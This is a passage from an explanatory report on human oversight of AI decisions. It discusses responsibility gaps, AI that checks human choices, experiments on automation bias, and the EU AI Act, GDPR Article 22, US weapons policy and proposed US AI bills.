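The support improved people's decisions only when it left them a single action. Reducing six actions to four or two did not help significantly. So the only design that made the drone safer was also the one that weakened the overseers' sense of responsibility. Participants with one action could still reject it, but people in all groups rejected every action they were offered in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because doing nothing would not have saved the drone.

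Participants who had two or more actions available felt responsible after a crash that none of them could have prevented. A company could exploit this by leaving a useless second button on the screen so that its operators keep feeling responsible for what the system does. Faas and colleagues warn against such pseudo-choices, which they argue should not satisfy legal requirements for oversight.

### Gaps that may be welcome

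Danaher argues that some responsibility gaps are worth having, whereas most of these writers treat them as something to close. Suppose a doctor can save only one of two patients, one aged 80 and the other 50. Whatever the doctor does, someone with a legitimate claim will die, and the doctor may feel guilty for years. Danaher calls such choices tragic and describes three ways of coping with them. People can convince themselves that there was no real conflict, hand the choice to someone else, or make it themselves and live with the consequences.

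Each response has a drawback. Denial depends on ignoring the truth, and people who take responsibility may suffer harsh and undeserved blame. Delegation usually moves the burden to another person, such as the content moderators who look at disturbing material so that social media users do not have to. A machine would not suffer this way, so Danaher thinks delegating some tragic choices to machines could reduce the total burden, if people accept a gap in responsibility. Danaher claims only that this is sometimes right, and warns that some automated systems make the burden heavier.

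Someone would still have to choose or approve the machine's priorities, such as always saving the younger patient. But a committee can choose a rule once, calmly, and without knowing the patients, which is easier than deciding at a bedside. In the Dutch triage experiment, participants felt less moral burden when the agent decided alone.

Danaher also reports a distinction between several kinds of responsibility gap, which helps to limit the argument. There may be nobody to blame for a harm, nobody to explain it publicly, nobody to pay for it, or nobody with a duty to prevent the next one. A hospital could reasonably stop looking for someone to blame when a fair rule leads to an unavoidable death, but the family would still need an explanation. The patient in the triage vignettes died because of a classification error, not a conflict between two patients' claims, so Danaher's argument would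 not excuse the nurse, the IT staff or the board.

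## AI as the checker of human decisions

The nurse in the triage vignettes was there to catch a machine's mistakes. Christen and colleagues suggest considering the reverse, where a person decides and an AI system looks for mistakes. In the missions they study, people must often decide under stress and with poor information.

### Two levels and four arrangements

Christen and colleagues distinguish two levels of control within a mission, both involving tactical decisions. At the oversight level, commanders define and choose options that could help fulfil the mission. At the operative level, people or machines carry out the tasks that follow. If a rescue team maps a disaster area with a drone, the drone's height, speed and flying time are operative matters. The decision to map the area again, to improve the chance of finding victims, belongs to the oversight level.

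The main actor at each level can be a human or an AI system, so there are four arrangements.

| Oversight | Operative | Form of control | In the stadium example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | Chain of command | An officer supervises a crew that chooses the crash site |
| Human | AI | "Meaningful human control" | An operator can veto the system's crash site |
| AI | Human | AI advice and veto | An operator chooses the site and an AI system checks the choice |
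| AI | AI | Left aside by Christen and colleagues | One AI system checks another's choice |

The law already has rules for humans checking other humans, and treats a war crime differently depending on whether a commander or an individual soldier failed. Christen and colleagues called AI checking AI "a distant possibility" in 2023, but developers now use AI systems to monitor AI agents.

### Why the human might decide first

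The argument for having AI check human decisions starts from the weaknesses of human supervision of AI. A supervisor has to anticipate a mistake to veto it in time, and the students in the spaceship game predicted an AI's landings less accurately than a human's. Machines that act faster are also harder to follow, and supervisors risk becoming scapegoats for the mistakes they miss.

Reversing the order is meant to solve both problems. The human chooses at the operative level, where people live or die, and the AI steps in if it detects signs of a stress-related error or the choice is clearly wrong. Human mistakes should be easier to predict than an AI's. The person who chose is also more clearly the author of the act, and can still overrule the AI. If the mission then fails, Christen and colleagues think this person will rightly be blamed.

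The spaceship game gives this argument too little support. It did not test whether an AI can predict human mistakes, so its result supports using a human checker as much as an AI one.

The point about authorship is stronger, but checking creates a new way for operators to become scapegoats. An operator will either have signed the machine's decision after giving in to a mistaken objection, much like a supervisor who failed to veto one, or have to explain why they rejected a recorded warning that was correct.

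The argument also covers only AI that checks human decisions. Sparrow and Henschke (2023), in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, expect armed forces to go further and put soldiers under the direction of AI systems. AI has advanced faster at mental work than robots have at moving through rubble or handling objects, so they think a machine could replace a commander sooner than it could replace the soldiers who clear a building. They think putting AI in charge may be a moral duty where it prevents soldiers from firing on their own side. Amazon's warehouses already work in a similar way, as software directs what workers collect and where they go to find it. In such teams the machine decides first, so a soldier who fires where the software directs has not made the choice any more than the supervisor in the original drone example.

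### The children in the park

Christen and colleagues illustrate their proposal with a second version of the stadium emergency. The AI system still predicts the attacker's path and displays possible crash sites, but it no longer recommends one. The operator checks who is in the park, finds the kindergarten's party there, and decides to bring the drone down at another site, where more people are likely to die. The system intervenes and recommends the park. The operator then makes the final decision and takes moral responsibility for it.

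In this story, the AI gives its advice only after the operator's first choice, and the operator makes the final decision. If the AI had a binding veto, the wreckage would land on the children, because the system would overrule the only person who had looked at the park, based on its density figures. The example therefore supports late advice, but it counts against the veto that Christen and colleagues include in their model.

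It also doesn't show that fewer people would die. Suppose there are 20 children in the park and 30 adults at the other site. An operator who spares the children makes a recognisably moral choice, and we know who made it, but ten more people die. Some would defend that choice and others would not. Clearer responsibility and safety are different benefits, so a city that wants both has to measure them separately.

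The comparison is also uneven because the operator looks into who is in the park only in the second version. Looking saves the children, and an operator with a veto could have looked too. Perhaps people look harder when no recommendation is on the screen, but that needs evidence. The second version also takes longer. In the earlier timing example, the operator would have to read an objection, assess it and respond within the 12 spare seconds.

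### What a late objection does to a good judgement

About half of the cadets in *Robots in the moral loop* changed their initial answer, but their dilemma had no correct answer. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) used cases where the evidence pointed clearly one way. In the first experiment, 150 people in Spain read witness statements and rated the probability that a defendant was guilty as low, medium or high. A supposed AI system also gave a verdict, which contradicted the evidence in the last of three cases.

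In that case, 66.2% of the people who judged before seeing the AI's verdict were right, compared with 36.8% of those who judged after seeing it. This supports having people decide first. But when the first group then saw the wrong verdict and could confirm or change their own answers, only 43.2% were right. Most of their advantage was gone, and the remaining difference from the other group at the same step was not statistically significant.

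Of the 74 people who had judged first, only 10 ended up with the AI's verdict, while 32 had the right answer and the other 32 chose "medium". The AI mostly made people unsure, which in a court might mean that an innocent defendant stays under suspicion. The AI gave its verdict without referring to the participant's answer. An explicit warning that the participant had made a mistake might have had more effect.

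Seeing the AI's verdict first helped people when the verdict was right. In the two cases where the AI agreed with the evidence, 63.2% of the people who saw its verdict first judged both correctly, compared with 35.1% of those who judged before seeing it. An organisation that hides the verdict until people have decided loses some of the AI's help to get an independent judgement, and still has to protect that judgement once the verdict is shown.

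In a test of recognising objects in road traffic, people working with an AI made more errors when they judged first than when the AI did. Söffker and Shyshova (2025), in *Reliability or ethics*, report that people working alone under time limits of 5 to 10 seconds were wrong about 22% of the time. The error rate was about 20% when the AI marked objects first and people checked them, and about 30% when people judged first and the AI prompted them to reconsider any disagreement. In the human-first arrangement, 574 of the 743 results that the study lists as corrected by the AI were wrong.

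Söffker and Shyshova report that the AI on its own had an error rate of only about 11%. They derived this from a standard object-detection score, which does not measure quite the same thing as the human error rates. A checker affects the outcome only when it disagrees with the person, so a good average score does not guarantee that its objections are right. A buyer should ask how often the AI is right when it disagrees.

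### Partners in crime

People can also fail to correct a machine because its mistake suits them. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *Algorithms as partners in crime*, ran online experiments on unethical decisions. In one set-up a machine could correct a human's decision, and in the other a human could correct a machine's.

When humans made the decisions, they decided similarly whether a machine or another person was correcting them. When they were supposed to correct the machine, they instead took advantage of its bad decisions. Krügel and colleagues conclude that we should not rely too much on the human in the loop as a moral safeguard, and that the results favour letting the human decide and the machine correct.

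The second finding is more important. The first suggests that a machine can replace a human checker without changing how people decide, but similar behaviour under both does not show that either made people more ethical. The second finding matters most where the person gains from the machine's error. An employee gains when expenses software pays too much, and a welfare department with a savings target gains when its software records debts that people don't owe, whereas a drone operator gains nothing from a badly chosen crash site.

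*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, reports that 95% of people were honest when they did a task themselves. About 75% were honest when they gave an AI explicit rules, and only 12% to 16% were when they programmed it another way. Zoe Rahwan, one of the researchers, thinks that AI creates "a convenient moral distance between people and their actions". These people asked a machine to cheat for them, whereas those in the earlier experiments let a machine's bad decision stand, so this is not a replication. But both results suggest that people behave worse when a machine performs the act, which is a reason to have humans perform it themselves.

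Much less is known about how people behave when a machine checks them. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) describes research on this as largely absent, even though tax authorities and online labour platforms increasingly use such checks.

### A machine that can overrule people

Professional tennis offers evidence from a real workplace. Since 2006, players at many tournaments have been able to challenge line calls using Hawk-Eye, a system of linked cameras that calculates where the ball landed. Officials make each call without seeing the system's reading. If a player challenges a call and the reading contradicts it, the call is reversed in front of the whole stadium.

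Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024), in *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, compared 109 men's tennis matches played before players could challenge calls with 589 played afterwards. Hawk-Eye had recorded where the balls landed in both periods, so the researchers could check even the calls that nobody challenged. They found no sign that officials took less care once a machine could correct them. For balls within 100 millimetres of the line, the officials' own error rate was 1.1 percentage points lower with the system, a difference that could be due to chance.

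The kind of error did change. When a ball landed up to 20 millimetres out, officials wrongly called it in more often, by 8.6 percentage points on a base of about 25%. When it landed up to 20 millimetres in, they wrongly called it out less often, by 4.1 points. A likely reason is that a wrong "out" call is more awkward to correct, because it stops the rally. If Hawk-Eye reverses the call, the umpire has to decide whether to award the point or replay it, and players may dispute that decision too.

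The tournaments did not adopt the system at random, and when Almog and colleagues compared only events that appeared in both periods, the pattern was somewhat weaker and no longer statistically significant. But after a reversal, officials also adjusted their close calls within the same match in a direction that avoided repeating the mistake.

An organisation that installs an AI checker should therefore expect it to change how people make the decisions it checks. Suppose the benefits software reviews every payment that a clerk approves but none that the clerk refuses. A clerk who dislikes being overruled then has a reason to refuse doubtful claims, and the software's record of corrected approvals will not include the families refused as a result.

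### Four conditions and an open question

Christen and colleagues list four points to settle before anyone adopts AI over human:

1. The AI must predict human mistakes at least as well as other humans do.
2. Protocols must lay down what follows an AI recommendation, so that it is clear who is responsible.
3. The AI must reduce the operator's stress and uncertainty. Its messages can add to the time pressure, so any time it saves, for instance by finding good options, has to be weighed against this.
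4. Organisations must consider giving the AI a veto against obvious human errors, and so must decide when a human may override that veto.

They leave open the last and hardest question, whether the human may override the machine's veto. A veto that the human may always override is only advice, but if the human may never override it, the machine has the final say and the claim that the human is the author of the decision becomes weak.

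Suppose a person makes 1,000 decisions between two options and gets 100 wrong. An AI checker blocks 60 of the mistakes but also 36 of the 900 good decisions, and each block switches the decision to the other option. The number of wrong decisions falls from 100 to 76, because the AI corrects 60 mistakes and introduces 36.

| Rule | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI check | 100 |
| Binding veto | 76 |
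| The person overrides 24 of the 36 wrong vetoes and 10 of the 60 right ones | 62 |
| The person overrides half of all vetoes, right or wrong | 88 |

Allowing overrides helps only if the person reverses more wrong vetoes than right ones. Most vetoes here are right, so a person who overrides at random does harm. Someone who is sure of every decision will override every veto and be back at 100.

Tennis avoids the question by dividing the work between the machine and the umpire. Hawk-Eye determines where the ball landed, with an average error of 3.6 millimetres, and the umpire decides what happens to an interrupted point. A similar rule could make an AI veto binding on facts that the machine measures better than people can, and leave value judgements to the human. It would not have let the machine overrule the operator about the park, because the system had estimated who was there and the operator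 had looked. A veto also needs a safe fallback. When an "out" call is reversed, the ball is simply called "in", but blocking a crash site without choosing another lets the bomb fly on to the stadium.

Another solution is to bring in a second person. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) tests a procedure in which a human and an AI system judge each case separately. If they agree, the decision stands, and if they disagree, a second human breaks the tie. The AI therefore cannot sway the first person's judgement or overrule it by itself.

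Suppose that the humans and the AI are each right in 80% of cases with two possible answers, and that their errors are unrelated. The first human and the AI are both right in 64% of cases and both wrong in 4%. They disagree in the remaining 32%, which the second human decides, correctly resolving another 25.6% of all cases. The procedure is therefore right in 89.6% of cases, and about two thirds of cases don't need a second person. The gain shrinks if the human and the AI tend to make the same mistakes, as they may when the AI has learned from past human decisions. It disappears if the AI is much better than the people. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, the procedure is right in 94.4% of cases, slightly less than the AI alone.

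In a comparison based on more than 50,000 human choices, the procedure did better than giving people AI advice with explanations, except where people were no more accurate than a coin flip. A benefits authority with ten days per claim could use it. A drone operator with 40 seconds probably could not wait for a second person, so the designers would have to decide beforehand whether the operator or the machine prevails when they disagree.

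## What the law requires at each level

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Its most detailed duties cover "high-risk" systems. Annex I covers AI in products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including hiring, credit scoring, predicting reoffending and deciding who receives public benefits, so the benefits authority's software would be high-risk. The Act will also require a second person to confirm a match from an AI system that identifies people at a distance before anybody acts on it. Providers and deployers have separate duties, so most duties are easy to assign to a level.

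### What providers must build

The European Commission publishes the amended Act article by article. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people who do so must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
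- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or override or reverse its output
- stop the system so that it comes to a halt in a safe state.

These are design duties, although they concern what happens at the tactical level. A provider has to build a system that a clerk can override, even if no clerk ever overrides it.

Article 14 generally leaves open what happens when the clerk does nothing, so software that suspends a payment unless a clerk objects and software that waits for the clerk's agreement could both comply. The duty to provide a safe halt suits some systems better than others. Benefits software can halt safely by leaving payments as they are, but if the drone defence halts, the bomb reaches the stadium. The Act allows for such differences by requiring these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate".

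Providers can build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. A provider could therefore meet part of its duty by instructing the deployer to have a trained employee examine every flag. This works only if the deployer assigns enough employees.

Automation bias is the only cognitive bias that the Act names. *Automation bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) criticises how the Act divides responsibility for it. The provider must make overseers aware of the bias, but the bias also depends on the system's design and the conditions of its use, which this duty does not adequately address. For example, a warning about automation bias does not give more time to a clerk who has only eight minutes for each claim.

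### Two people for a biometric match

Remote biometric identification compares people's faces or other physical features with a database, usually without their active involvement. For example, a system might compare faces filmed in a railway station with those on a wanted list. Article 14 forbids the deployer to act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. These people are in the loop by Baum and Laux's definitions. Article 14 itself requires this arrangement only for remote biometric identification.

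Suppose an officer wrongly confirms 30% of false matches and wrongly rejects 10% of true ones. That officer would confirm 30 of 100 false matches and 90 of 100 true ones. If two officers must both confirm a match and their mistakes are unrelated, the numbers fall to 9 and 81. The second check prevents 21 wrongful actions but causes nine more true matches to be rejected.

In practice, the officers' mistakes will probably be related, because a stranger who looks enough like a suspect to fool one officer may well fool another. If both officers make the same mistakes, all 30 false matches still get through. An officer who knows a colleague has already confirmed the match is also likely to look less carefully, so the requirement to check separately matters as much as the number of checkers.

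The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A legislature can therefore remove the second check in areas where a false match may lead to arrest or deportation.

Under the Commission's *Article 26*, the police still may not take a decision with an adverse legal effect on a person solely because a system matched that person in recorded material. To use such a system in a targeted search for a suspect, they need authorisation from a court or a comparable authority, beforehand or within 48 hours. They do not need it for the initial identification of a suspect from verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. If the authority refuses, the police must stop the search and delete the personal data linked to it.

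### What deployers must do

Article 26 also requires deployers to use a high-risk system according to its instructions and to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". They must keep the system's logs for at least six months, tell workers before using it on them, and inform people when it helps to make decisions about them.

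Deployers are otherwise free to organise their staff, and the article sets no minimum time per case. If the benefits authority assigned one clerk to 12,000 flags a year, an inspector could argue that eight minutes per flag is too little support, and the authority could reply that the Act gives no figure.

Under the article's most powerful duty, a deployer that has reason to think a system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, even when staff follow the instructions, must inform the provider and the regulator and suspend use of the system. Australia's welfare department had no such duty, and it kept averaging incomes for more than two years after a tribunal ruled the practice unlawful.

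The AI Act would probably not have stopped Robodebt. Its definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people, and Robodebt's central calculation was a division. A government could therefore avoid the high-risk duties by choosing cruder software.

Article 27 of the EU AI Act comes closest to regulating the original decision to deploy. It requires some deployers to assess how a system listed in Annex III may affect fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and users of systems for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Recital 96 lists education, healthcare, social services and housing as examples of these public services. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt, and an ordinary private employer that screens job applicants does not need an assessment, even though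 its software is high-risk.

The assessment covers some of the six parts of the benefits authority's strategic decision better than others.

| Part of the decision | What the assessment must contain |
|---|---|
| Use or non-use | No comparison with managing without the system |
| Purpose | The process in which the deployer will use the system, in line with its intended purpose |
| Setting | How long and how often the deployer will use it, and which groups it is likely to affect |
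| Limits | The specific risks of harm to those groups, but no required limit on use |
| Staffing of oversight | A description of the oversight measures |
| Conditions for withdrawal | What the deployer will do if the risks materialise, including how people can complain |

This resembles the written justification that Green wants from agencies but requires less. The deployer does not have to show that the system improves on human decisions or that the oversight works. It must notify the regulator of the results but does not need approval or public consultation. An authority could accurately state that one clerk will review 12,000 flags and then deploy the system.

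*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that Article 27 sets a minimum for public bodies, so national authorities may examine a system more rigorously before deployment. The duties on providers, however, are fully harmonised, largely so that AI products can circulate freely within the EU. A national parliament that supported Green's proposal could therefore require a public vote before a welfare agency uses a scoring system, but it could not add its own design requirements for providers of such systems.

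### What applies in December 2026

None of the high-risk duties described above applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and a year later for the products in Annex I. In July 2026 the European Union postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, citing late technical standards and member states' slowness in setting up enforcement authorities. The Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* shows the new dates.

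| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain AI practices, and a duty concerning staff's AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties, and enforcement of the rules that already apply |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI for non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Articles 14, 26 and 27 for the uses in Annex III |
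| 2 August 2028 | Articles 14 and 26 for the products in Annex I |

Many existing systems will stay outside the high-risk rules even after these dates. If a provider lawfully sells one copy of a credit-scoring system before 2 December 2027, it may keep selling the same model, and banks may start using it, without any of the new duties. The exemption ends if the provider significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

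A design decision brings an old system under the Act, but a strategic decision about where to use it may not. If a bank adopts an old scoring model in 2029 for customers quite unlike those of earlier users, it creates a new risk without changing the design, so the model may stay outside the Act. A provider that wants to fix a serious weakness in the same model may have to put the whole system through the new requirements, which gives it a reason to delay the fix.

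The Omnibus also weakened the AI literacy duty, which was already in force. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. They now have to take measures to help staff develop that knowledge, but do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

The bans that started on 2 December treat providers and deployers differently. A provider may not release a system meant to produce the forbidden images, or one that foreseeably and reproducibly produces them and lacks reasonable safeguards. A deployer breaks the law only if it uses a system to produce them. An advertising agency may therefore lawfully use a poorly protected image generator to make ordinary pictures, even if the provider had no right to release it.

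### Article 22 of the GDPR and the SCHUFA judgment

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018 and covers simple calculations as well as AI. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Suspending a benefit or refusing a loan would normally qualify.

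Such decisions are allowed only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. If an organisation relies on a contract or on consent, the person can demand human intervention, put their own case and contest the decision. These rights give the subject a say that they otherwise lack at all three levels. The intervention usually comes after the decision, so a family may have gone without money before anyone looks at the file.

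An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign each decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a similar problem in December 2023 (case C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores people on how likely they are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA explained its method only in outline and withheld the weights of the factors as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lenders made the decisions.

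The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise, there would be a gap in legal protection, because the lender that makes the formal decision may not know how the agency calculated the score, and the agency, which does know, would not have to answer for it under Article 22.

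Under Baum and Laux's definitions, a bank employee who must approve each refusal is in the loop for the lending decision. But nobody is in the loop for the score, and in the Court's view that earlier step can already decide the outcome. The judgment therefore shifts attention from the employee to the organisation that built and ran the scoring system. According to Baum and Laux, whether other scores, rankings and recommendations legally count as decisions is a separate question of interpretation.

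Under this test, whether Article 22 covers the credit agency's scoring depends on how its customers use the scores. The test is hard to apply because the Court gave no figure for how strongly a lender must rely on a score. A bank might refuse 95% of applicants with low scores because it follows the scores, or because the same applicants also have low incomes and large debts. To distinguish these explanations, an investigator could compare applicants with similar finances but different scores. If their chances of getting a loan differ sharply, the bank is relying heavily on the scores.

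At the strategic level, Article 35 of the GDPR also requires an organisation to assess the impact on data protection before it starts high-risk processing. Such processing includes systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal effects. The Digital Omnibus will let deployers reuse parts of this assessment for the one that Article 27 of the AI Act requires.

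### Presence and effectiveness

Baum and Laux argue that Article 22 of the GDPR and Article 14 of the AI Act set different standards for human involvement. The wording of Article 22 concerns whether a human was present in the decision process, while Article 14 requires people to be able to oversee the system effectively. An official who signs 200 suspensions without reading them may satisfy the wording of Article 22 but provides no oversight. Baum and Laux conclude that a well-prepared supervisor with a veto may protect people better than a compulsory signature.

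This contrast is weaker in practice than in the legal text. European data protection authorities have long advised that organisations cannot avoid Article 22 by adding a token human reviewer, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In SCHUFA, the court likewise considered how much the score determined the outcome rather than whether a human was formally involved. Article 14 only requires the provider to make effective oversight possible, so whether a particular clerk actually oversees anything depends on how the deployer applies Article 26.

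A regulator that wants to enforce effectiveness also has to measure it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes possible tests, from simple checklists to costly experiments. A checklist can show that the software has a stop button and that the clerks attended a course, but not how many wrong flags they catch.

An experiment can measure the share of errors that clerks catch, but it has to be fairly large. If an inspector plants 100 errors among the clerks' files and they catch 80, their true rate could plausibly be between about 71% and 87%. Without planted errors, the inspector would have to find real ones, which takes thousands of full investigations if errors are rare. The AI Act also does not specify what share of errors an effective overseer must catch.

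Laux and Ruschemeier consider the duty concerning automation bias especially hard to enforce. To prove that bias caused a mistake, someone must know what the right decision was and what the clerk would have decided without the machine. Suppose two groups of clerks assess the same correct claims, and 40% of those who see the claims wrongly flagged suspend payment, compared with 15% of those who see no flag. If a flag never deters a clerk from suspending payment, it caused 25 of every 40 wrongful suspensions in the flagged group. A court could then conclude that bias probably caused a given family's suspension, with a likelihood of 62.5%, but the family's file would not show whether it was one of the 25. For decisions that require judgement, such as which child most needs a place in care, there may be no agreed right answer against which to count errors.

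### Weapons

The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes. In the United States, the main rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, whose current version dates from January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

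At the strategic level, the directive requires senior officials to review and approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins and again before the armed forces field it. At the first review, officials can stop a project before anyone has spent much money on it, and at the second they can consider test results. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the reviews if there is an urgent military need.

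Some weapons do not need this approval, including those that attack only targets an operator has selected. Supervised systems that defend staffed bases and vehicles against sudden attacks are also often exempt. A drone defence like the one at the stadium would probably be exempt on a US base, even though its operator might have only seconds to intervene.

The directive does not require a human to approve each attack. An analysis in *International Law Studies*, a journal of the US Naval War College, divides control over such weapons among developers, commanders and operators, and the directive's provisions can be sorted the same way.

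| Who | What they control under the directive |
|---|---|
| Developers | Whether the weapon keeps to the intended area and time, and ends the attack or seeks further instructions if it cannot |
| Commanders | Whether to use the weapon in a particular operation, under the law of war and the rules of engagement |
| Operators | How to use the weapon with appropriate care, and when to intervene if its design allows it |

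Dividing control this way makes each group depend on the others. A commander can judge whether a weapon suits a valley with two villages only if its developers have tested it on similar ground and reported its failures.

The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" has never had a clear definition. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee tried to add detail in its draft of the annual defence bill. The draft would require that operators be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control, and that the system record how it selected its targets. It would also write the directive's review process into law, making it harder for a future defence secretary to abolish, and set up a register of failures and near misses.

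The draft defense bill includes much of a separate bill promoted by Senator Mark Kelly. That bill aimed to keep humans in authority over lethal force, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous systems and AI.

The draft is stricter on nuclear weapons. It would forbid using AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate one. It would not forbid AI from helping to choose the targets, though a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would. Under the draft, a president could therefore decide to launch while relying on a list of targets that a machine drew up, much as a judge can pass a sentence after reading a risk score.

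Enforcement may be the weakest part of the draft. In the same year, the office that would have to check whether the weapons work in realistic conditions faced a proposed budget cut of two thirds. Reviewers can approve a weapon responsibly only if someone has tested it, so a cut there would weaken the strategic decision even if every review still took place.

After US President Trump and Chinese President Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026) reported that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reported that China's account called for keeping AI "always under human control", while Trump spoke of "joint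 guardrails" without giving details.

Even a written promise between governments to keep humans involved would leave open how much control those humans have. To check whether the other was keeping it, each government would need to know at which level the human acts and what that person can see and change.

### US bills on the release of AI models

Several members of Congress want to regulate the release of powerful AI models, a strategic decision that companies now mostly make for themselves. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026), none of their three main proposals had become law as of 4 December 2026. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require models to be evaluated and allow the government to block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

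| Proposal | Main difference from the others |
|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Developers need approval before they release an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft with one Republican backer) | Government evaluators work inside AI companies, and developers are liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties |

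The MONITOR Act would reverse the usual burden. If the government only has the power to block dangerous models, it must find a reason to stop a release. Under an approval rule, the developer cannot release a model until the government agrees. As with a clerk's veto and approval, the difference matters most when staff are short. If 20 models are waiting and the regulator can examine only five, the other 15 go on sale unexamined under a veto but must wait under an approval rule.

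The SAFE AI Act would apply before release by letting the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow. It would also make developers pay for the harm their models do to outsiders. Unlike an inspection, this liability would give developers a reason to improve a design even where no official has thought of the problem. But most of the Act's measures would start only 18 months after it became law, and capabilities can change considerably in that time.

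Even if a regulator had to approve a model before release, each deployer would still have to decide whether the model suits its own cases. A regulator can test a model for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks, but it cannot test how the model will work in every clinic, school and benefits office that may later buy access.

### How the regimes divide the levels

| Regime | Level it regulates most closely | What it leaves most open |
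|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14, 26 and 27 (from December 2027 at the earliest) | Design: what the provider must make possible | Strategic: whether the deployer should use the system at all |
| AI Act, bans | Strategic: practices that are off limits | Tactical: how people supervise the uses that remain legal |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Tactical: whether a human really takes part in a decision about a person | Design: which goal, data and threshold produce the score |
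| Directive 3000.09 | Strategic: senior approval before development and before fielding | Tactical: how much human judgement is "appropriate" in an attack |
| MONITOR Act (bill) | Strategic: release by the developer | Strategic and tactical: what each deployer and its staff do with the model |

The AI Act comes closest to covering all three levels, but its duties at the strategic and tactical levels are less specific than those on design. This is partly because it comes from EU product law, which requires manufacturers to make a product safe before selling it. That approach works well for a stop button but less well for a caseload, which the buyer can increase after the sale.

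In December 2026, the law requires less of the benefits authority than the length of the AI Act suggests. If the authority starts scoring claims now, it must assess the impact on data protection and take measures to support its clerks' knowledge of AI. It must also make sure that a person with real authority takes part in each suspension, unless a law with proper safeguards allows the software to act alone. If it buys an existing system and the provider does not significantly change the design, it may not have to comply with the high-risk rules until August 2030.
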